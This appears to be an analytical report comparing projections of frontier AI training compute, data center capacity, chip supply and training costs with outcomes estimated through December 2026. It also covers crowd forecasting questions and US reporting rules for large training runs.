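Planned sites show how much the upper limit on training compute could rise. The table assumes a training run at the largest site, using 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, that lasts either 90 days or 8.6 months, the longest duration that Epoch AI's economic model supports.

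| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents | 90-day run | 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | December 2026 | 1.5 million | 7.9×10²⁷ FLOP | 2.3×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, after expansion | Early 2027 | 2.1 million | 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP | 3.3×10²⁸ FLOP |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 1.9×10²⁸ FLOP | 5.5×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 2028 | 5.2 million | 2.8×10²⁸ FLOP | 8.2×10²⁸ FLOP |

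If training compute grew fivefold a year from Astra, the largest run would reach 2.4×10²⁸ FLOP in September 2028. A developer would need most of Hyperion for 90 days to complete it, or about 30% of Hyperion for 8.6 months. Physical capacity therefore doesn't rule out the fivefold trend before late 2028, but it makes a run of 10²⁹ FLOP at a single site very unlikely by then.

These projections can change abruptly. On 2 December 2026 Epoch AI raised its projection for Google's own site in Cedar Rapids from 670,000 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Expected power only slightly more than doubled, so much of the increase came from assuming more efficient chips.

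An earlier forecast held up well. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A year later, Epoch AI estimated 1.475 million. Construction was well under way at the time of the forecast, so this is a fair test of predictions one year ahead but not of those for 2028.

### How long construction takes

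Forecasts based on physical evidence extend only as far ahead as the construction they track. Epoch AI treats the first land clearing as the start of a project. Unless other evidence suggests a later date, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which leaves time to install and connect the computers.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus 2 was much faster, partly because it started with an existing building. Its first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began, and it reached 946 megawatts about eight months later. Google's Fort Wayne site took about 27 months from the first entry in Epoch AI's timeline to operation.

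Most of the data center sites that will matter in 2027 and 2028 are already visible, but a site for 2030 may not yet have a permit. Visible projects can also stall, as Microsoft's did when it paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Supplying power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI found in 2024 that developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but that new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines typically took about ten years.

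SpaceXAI avoided much of this delay by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview counted 59 of them in satellite images from mid-May 2026. In April, the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups had sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. The company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A court order to shut down turbines could therefore reduce the site's usable computing capacity even if the number of chips stayed the same.

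### The limits Epoch AI estimated for 2030

To look beyond projects now under construction, forecasters have to estimate what industry could build. In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that runs last two to nine months.

| Constraint | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest run |
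|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | Networks similar to today's | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Taking all the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

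The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

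The main obstacles to producing more chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30–100% a year. It estimated that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to total about 100 million.

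The limit that data places on training compute follows from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, under which compute equals 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could roughly double the supply of tokens, allowing about four times as much compute. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, because it was unsure how well such data would work at scale.

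Latency limits how quickly a training run can finish, however many chips it uses. Training processes tokens in batches and updates the weights after each batch, so one batch must finish before the next can start. A larger model has more layers, which also run in sequence. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit.

### Training across several sites

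A developer that cannot get enough power in one place could split each batch of training data among several data centers, which would then need to exchange results only once per batch. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, although the distance between its sites is unknown.

Epoch AI calculated how much network delay would limit a training run spread across sites in the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore make about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, the run could reach 6×10³¹ FLOP, far above the limit set by power.

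The amount of data that the links can carry is a tighter constraint. A single modern network switch would take about 5 seconds per batch to send the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install many switches and cables in parallel, however, and the extra cables would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that the links achievable by 2030 would allow 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP.

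If this is right, the limit on a training run would be the developer's total supply of suitable chips, rather than the capacity of its largest site. A developer with three large sites could in principle train on all of them, so an observer who looked only at the biggest would underestimate how much computing power the developer could use.

### What has changed since 2024

Data center power capacity has grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI had considered campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts likely by 2030, but Colossus 2 passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2.3 gigawatts at Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could devote 8 gigawatts to one training run by 2030. OpenAI now expects its total capacity to exceed 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

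Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the most recent year measured, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. The 2024 study identified the right bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of processors, had limited chip production in 2025.

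Nobody has yet tested the limits that data and latency place on training compute. The low end of the range for the data limit is more than 60 times Astra's estimated training compute, and the low end of the range for the latency limit is about 3,000 times that estimate.

The weakest assumption is the share of its capacity that a developer will use for one training run. To estimate the power available for a single run, Epoch AI assumed that a company might devote 80% of its AI capacity to it. Astra's pretraining used chips equal to about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At that share, a developer would need more than five times the total capacity it would need at 80% for the same run. The study's figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP still looks physically possible for 2030, and perhaps conservative, but it is a poor prediction of what a developer will choose. To reach it by the end of 2030, training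 compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from Astra, somewhat faster than the recent threefold pace.

### How much of the world's compute frontier developers use

A developer's supply lies between the capacity of a single site and the world total. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time. Its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

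To convert these figures into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, while a GB200 needs about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. The 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 could therefore power from 0.9 million H100-equivalents, if all the chips were H100s, to 1.6 million, if all were GB200s. A separate estimate based on cloud spending and rental prices puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based estimate of 1.74 million.

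Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The table compares Epoch AI's company figures, updated in September, with the May estimates of 16 million or 12 million operating H100-equivalents worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
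|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.1 million | | 38% | 51% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate that capacity, but satellite images support an estimate of this size, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the time.

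### Why developers can outgrow supply for only a few years

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. A developer can keep this up only by taking a larger share of the total, and its share cannot exceed 100%:

**years until developers use everything = ln(1 ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)**

You illustrates the point with OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20% share. If the two companies grow fourfold a year and the world grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The next table extends the calculation to all five developers, assuming each grows fourfold a year, and to slower growth in world supply of 2.6-fold a year.

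| Developers | Starting share | World supply grows 3× a year | World supply grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |
| All five | 38% | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |

The limit would arrive between early 2028 and mid-2031, counting from the end of 2025. In practice, growth would slow earlier, since other companies would pay to keep some chips. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when You wrote, which suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with other buyers for a tight supply.

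Developers could avoid the slowdown if world chip production grew faster, but the cost would soon become enormous. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for the world's output of chips to grow fourfold. You expects AI capital expenditure to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and nearly $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's current economic output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

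The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. With the same improvement in chips, new computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent sales figures. Even this pace is hard to finance. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at five of the largest companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

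Even if the supply of chips grew more slowly, available computing power would keep increasing, because new chips add to those already running. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in one year and annual sales then stay level. The stock would still grow by 62% the next year and 38% the year after.

A developer could also keep up fivefold annual growth in its largest training run for about a year without new chips, by raising the share of its chips used for that run from 15% to 80%. This would leave very little compute for customers and experiments.

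### From total capacity to one training run

A site's capacity does not show who uses it. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming software. How they divide the chips is not public. Many other rental agreements are entirely secret. Developers also need chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

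Satellite images would not have helped predict the size of GPT-5's training run, which was smaller than GPT-4.5's even though OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025. Physical evidence would have worked much better for Astra. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site held about 250,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 until at least late March 2026. Astra's 100,000 chips would equal about 253,000 H100s if they were GB200s, so the run probably used almost the whole site as it stood that winter. Running the site for 90 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would give 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP, which is within 30% of Epoch AI's estimate for the model.

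But an observer would have had to know that OpenAI would train Astra at Abilene and nowhere else to make that forecast. The same calculation gives 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP for Amazon's campus in Indiana, the world's largest site in late March 2026. It gives 4.7×10²⁷ FLOP for all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, seven times the figure for Abilene.

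## What forecasters predicted and how it turned out

People have published forecasts of training scale since at least 2018, and a number of them can now be compared with what happened. Most of the outcomes are estimates by Epoch AI, so a forecast of run size that differs from its estimate by less than a factor of 3 may have been right.

### The trend that was too steep to last

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* measured the compute used to train the most influential AI models. It found that compute for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year.

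Lohn and Musser (2022) extended this trend to later years in *AI and Compute*, a paper that reused OpenAI's title. The trend implied a training run of 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, about 5.5 times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021, it implied a run of 8.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Google's PaLM, released four months later, used 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirty-fifth as much. If continued to September 2026, the trend would give 8×10³⁰ FLOP, more than 8,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

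Lohn and Musser argued that growth at this pace would end within two or three years and might already have slowed. Their main argument was cost. At Google's cloud prices, the trend implied the following costs.

| Date | Cost of the largest run | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
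| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would have passed US economic output by May 2027.

Lohn and Musser also expected chips to run out. They estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every one of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

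They identified communication between chips as a third obstacle, and arguably the main one. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model from Nvidia and Microsoft, ran on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

Lohn and Musser were right about the trend. Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. They also expected future progress to come from "more modest increases in compute", and advised the US government to prioritize talented researchers over computing power. But training Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 and more than 20 times as many GPUs as Megatron-Turing. A policymaker who took the paper to mean that rapid scaling was nearly over would have been badly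 misled.

Lohn and Musser came much closer with a forecast for a single model. They estimated that training GPT-4 would take at least 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year (about 2.8 million GPU-days). GPT-4's actual training compute is estimated at 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Leaked figures cited by Transformer suggest that training used 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days, or 2.3–2.5 million GPU-days.

Some of this was luck. Lohn and Musser had defined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. If GPT-4 had used that many parameters for every token, 2×10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough to train it on only 190 billion tokens, less text than GPT-3 was trained on.

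### A billion dollars by 2025

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a long report in 2020 on when AI might transform the world economy. Part of the report was a forecast of the largest affordable training run, which Cotra calculated by multiplying two projections:

**largest run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar**

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars and each dollar to buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known training run of 2025, for Grok 4, used an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

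Cotra's forecasts of spending and of compute per dollar were each less accurate than the compute forecast they produced, because their errors roughly cancelled out. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours to train. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the run cost about $370–740 million, so Cotra's spending figure was 1.4 to 2.7 times too high, before adjusting for inflation. But each dollar bought 1.7 to 3.4 times as much compute as Cotra had assumed. Cotra had warned that the hardware price forecasts were the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

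After 2025, Cotra expected spending to double every two years and compute per dollar to double every two and a half. Training compute would then grow only 1.9-fold a year and reach 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, about 20% more than the estimate for Astra. Six-year-old forecasts in this field have seldom been this close, although this one would no longer match after one more large training run.

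### What the tournament forecasters missed

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the comparison with Cotra's figures, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts in subjects related to existential risk.

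The organisers asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median answers of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024, at an estimated cost of $390 million. That is about 11 times the superforecasters' median and 6.5 times the experts'.

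OpenAI had probably passed the superforecasters' figure before the tournament ended. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022 and puts its cost at around $100 million. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate was $60 million. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023, so the panel was forecasting spending two years ahead without knowing what developers were spending at the time.

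Participants who gave low figures argued that training costs had held steady at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, and that better methods and cheaper compute would offset growth in model size. They relied on published models, but the leading developers were already working on newer ones.

The panel's forecasts for later years were even further off. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year up to 2050, and experts by 6–20%. At 11% a year, spending would grow from $35 million to $43 million by 2026, but renting the chips for Astra's pretraining cost roughly $0.4–1.4 billion.

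Errors like these carry over into other forecasts. Epoch AI's model predicted when transformative AI would arrive, partly from spending on training. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that, across the whole tournament, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had nearly identical accuracy scores on short-run questions.

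### Ten-billion-dollar runs and gigawatt clusters

By 2024, prominent forecasters were more likely to overestimate spending. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a podcast interview that summer that models then in use had cost about $100 million to train, and that some in training would cost closer to $1 billion. He thought training runs costing $10 billion or even $100 billion could come in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

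No known training run has cost $10 billion so far, though Amodei's forecast has another year to come true. How far off it is depends on whether one counts the cost of renting the chips or buying them. The chips for Astra's pretraining cost at most about $1.4 billion to rent, and the forecast is about seven times that upper estimate. Buying the same chips would cost $5–6 billion, at the $20,000–25,000 per H100-equivalent that Dean uses for 2025 and 2026, which is within a factor of 2 of Amodei's forecast.

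In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated past growth and projected a training cluster of about a million H100-equivalents by around 2026, drawing about a gigawatt and costing tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At Dean's prices, its chips would cost $22–28 billion.

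That forecast was very accurate for the cluster, but the largest known training run used only about a quarter as many H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner's figure for around 2028, 10 million H100-equivalents in one cluster, looks about twice the capacity of the largest site Epoch AI expects by then.

One forecast that estimated training compute from spending was fairly accurate. *Largest AI model in 2 years from $10B*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was still the largest known training run, estimated that a developer could train a model with about 10²⁷ FLOP within two years after spending $10 billion on chips, with a 90% range of 3×10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷. xAI came closest to that level of spending, with about $7 billion spent on AI servers in 2024. Its Grok 4 was trained with half the compute of the central estimate, which is within the forecast's range.

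### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The scenario's compute figures come from Dean's forecast, the most detailed one discussed here.

Dean expected the leading company to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, another of 4×10²⁷ by February 2026 and a third of 2×10²⁸ by March 2027. The last figure counts 16-bit operations, and Dean gives 4×10²⁸ if the company trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

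The largest known training run in May 2025 was Grok 3, which used about a third of the forecast compute. By February 2026 the largest was Grok 4, which used an eighth of the compute forecast for that month. Astra, still the largest run in Epoch AI's database in December 2026, used about a quarter of the compute that Dean had expected by February 2026 and one twenty-first of what he expects by March 2027.

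The March deadline has not passed, but it is very unlikely that any developer will meet it. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2, at its December capacity, for a single training run in 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take more than seven months to reach 2×10²⁸ FLOP. To finish by March, it would have had to start in August, before many of the chips were in place.

Dean's method makes it possible to find the source of the error. For each run, he multiplied the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share, the fraction of that company's compute used for training, and the length of the run.

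| Input | Dean's figure | Outcome, from Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| Leading company's share of that stock | 9% | 9% (OpenAI) |
| Share of OpenAI's compute used for training in 2024 | 40% | About 7% of spending, counting only final runs |
| Length of the run | 8 to 12 months | Perhaps 3 months for Astra's pretraining |

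Dean's estimates of the chips and who would hold them were very accurate, but Dean misjudged how OpenAI would use its chips. Dean put research experiments at only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and synthetic data generation at 20%. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other development work, including synthetic data, made up about two-thirds of that year's spending.

For the run due in March 2027, Dean's inputs imply 1.9 million H100-equivalents training for almost a year. Astra's pretraining used about 253,000, for an assumed 90 days in the worked example. Dean's run therefore uses 7.6 times as many chips for 3.9 times as long, which accounts for the whole 29-fold gap between his 2×10²⁸ FLOP and the worked example's 6.8×10²⁶ FLOP.

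Dean labeled the sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and the section on how companies would use their chips a best guess. The headline forecast was wrong, but these confidence labels were right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project reached a similar verdict in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no run had exceeded GPT-4.5, though they stressed that they were very unsure. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4.5, so the two groups disagree even about the size of past training runs. The forecast of 4×10²⁷ FLOP was too high by a factor of 8 on Epoch AI's figures and by a factor of 19 on Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess.

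The scenario has been more accurate on money and electricity. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found it largely correct on leading developers' revenue, AI's worldwide power use and annual data center spending.

### A forecast that nothing would happen until 2027

Josh You of Epoch AI made a more cautious forecast in autumn 2025. He told Transformer that a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably not appear until 2027. He cited OpenAI's shortage of chips and how fast capacity would have to expand to return to hundredfold growth per GPT generation. A new generation every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. A new generation every three years would require almost fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible.

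Epoch AI's estimate for Astra is 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, 6% below the 10²⁷ threshold. If that estimate is right, You's forecast that no run would reach the threshold before 2027 was correct, though it somewhat underestimated how close developers would get. If the LessWrong estimate of 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for another 2026 model is correct, the forecast was wrong by some months.

### Which quantities forecasters predicted best

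The table sets each forecast against the closest outcome known in December 2026. Costs of runs are for renting chips.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, extended | 2018 | 8.6×10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021 | 2.5×10²⁴ (PaLM, April 2022) | 35× too high |
| Cotra, run size | 2020 | 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | 5×10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 20% too low |
| Cotra, cost of run | 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | $0.4–0.7 billion (Grok 4) | 1.4–2.7× too high |
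| Lohn and Musser, GPT-4 | 2022 | 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP | 2×10²⁵ | 2× too high |
| Superforecasters, cost of run | 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | 11× too low |
| Experts, cost of run | 2022 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | 6.5× too low |
| Amodei, cost of run | 2024 | $10 billion or more, 2025–2027 | $0.4–1.4 billion (Astra) | At least 7× too high so far |
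| Aschenbrenner, largest cluster | 2024 | 1 million H100-equivalents by about 2026 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2, June 2026) | 10% too low |
| Dean, world stock of chips | 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 20 million | 10% too low |
| Dean, run size | 2025 | 4×10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 | 5×10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 8× too high |
| Dean, run size | 2025 | 2×10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027 | 9.4×10²⁶ (Astra) | 21× too high so far |
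| You, run size | 2025 | No 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run until 2027 | 9.4×10²⁶ (Astra) | None, by a 6% margin |

Forecasters were most accurate about computing capacity. Aschenbrenner and Dean were both within about 10%, as was Epoch AI when it predicted the size of Colossus 2 a year ahead. Capacity for individual companies was harder to predict. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but the company had about 620,000 in total at the end of the year.

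Most errors in forecasts of run size were overestimates. A forecaster who starts from computing capacity has to multiply it by the share of chips used in one run and by the run's length, both of which developers decide privately. Dean assumed that a developer would put over a third of its compute into a single run for most of a year, and Epoch AI's study of the limits for 2030 assumed an even larger share. The undisclosed runs discussed earlier could shrink these errors, but Dean's figure for February 2026 would be right only if one of those runs was several times larger than Astra.

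The 2022 panel greatly underestimated the cost of a single training run, while Amodei's forecast has so far been much too high. Forecasts of companies' total spending and revenue have tended to be too low. Dean expected the leading company to spend $30–40 billion on compute in 2026, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that participants in a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 underestimated leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

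A dozen forecasts are too few to support firm rules, and people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones. Cotra's success may partly reflect selection, since many people published projections in 2020 and one of them was likely to land near the right answer. The difference between capacity and run size is more convincing because it appears within a single forecast by Dean, so the forecaster and date are the same for both.

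### How crowds forecast a run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Forecasting platforms turn predictions into questions with fixed wording and a deadline, and score everyone who answers. To inform policy decisions, the RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts from analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and from volunteers around the world.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about models trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP. It opened on 17 September 2025 and covers models published by 31 May 2027. Forecasters give one probability that an American organisation will train such a model and another that a non-American one will. Both could do so, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%.

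| Date | US organisation | Non-US organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 76% | 54% |
| 17 December 2025 | 81% | 55% |
| Mid-January 2026 | 85% | 56% |
| 27 January 2026 | 86% | 56% |

These are the crowd's consensus figures from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, all from before Astra. A yes for the United States now looks more likely than the 86% the crowd gave it, because Epoch AI would have to raise its estimate for Astra by only 7% to produce a yes, and developers have several more months and much larger sites to work with.

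The 56% forecast for other countries looks much too high. The seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. Training Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took an estimated 3×10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the question's threshold.

Another crowd forecast, from the play-money prediction market Manifold, makes the figure look even odder. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* gave a 71% chance that someone in China would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2027. If most non-American candidates are Chinese, the two forecasts together imply that a developer that reached 10²⁶ FLOP by December would have nearly an 80% chance of reaching ten times as much by the following May. But the Manifold market had only 13 traders, so its forecast is also weak evidence.

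The initiative ranks forecasters by relative Brier score. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 86% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.74 if it does not. The relative version compares each person's score with the crowd's, so forecasters gain nothing by copying the consensus, and one who thinks 56% is far too high has a reason to say so.

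Crowd forecasts have been reasonably accurate when the outcome was measurable. In one round of the Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the median forecast was equivalent to 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP and the result was 1.2×10²⁴. In another Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for one year was $128 million and the result was $178 million. Both results fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution.

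### Settling a question about an unpublished number

The organisers will settle the 10²⁷ FLOP question using a developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate. If neither exists, they will wait for Epoch AI to publish an estimate, and will consult other experts only if Epoch AI stops producing them. They ignore Epoch AI's confidence grades, so a "speculative" estimate counts as much as a "confident" one.

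In practice, participants are therefore forecasting what Epoch AI will publish, which can easily differ from the truth for a model as close to the threshold as Astra. Epoch AI's estimate for Astra is 9.4×10²⁶, just below the threshold of 10²⁷. If Epoch AI's error ranges follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 10²⁷, and that the event has therefore already happened, is 46% if the estimate is graded "confident" and 48% if it is graded "likely".

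Small changes in which compute is counted could also decide the result. Astra's estimate may leave out reinforcement learning, and adding 6×10²⁵ FLOP for it would be enough to resolve the RAND question as yes. You's forecast covered only pretraining, so the same model could produce that yes without contradicting his forecast.

The organisers will void the question if new information shows that a model published before 17 September 2025 had already reached 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is half that. On the same assumptions as for Astra, the chance that Grok 4's true figure exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP is 15% if the estimate is rated "confident" and 31% if it is rated "likely".

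A training run can also go uncounted because nobody publishes an estimate of its compute. Suppose forecasters are 95% sure that an American developer will train a large enough model in time, and 90% sure that Epoch AI or the developer will then publish a figure above the threshold. They should answer 86%, but readers couldn't tell from that number which of the two doubts was larger.

Forecasting questions that depend on a government's finding can also go unresolved. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether American officials would find that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report training runs of that size. Less than a month later, xAI released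 Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

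## What governments can find out before a training run begins

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, briefly gave the US government information that forecasters lack. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe "ongoing or planned" training, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over safety test results.

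The order also required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Officials would therefore have received two reports relevant to most very large runs, one about the planned training and one about the cluster.

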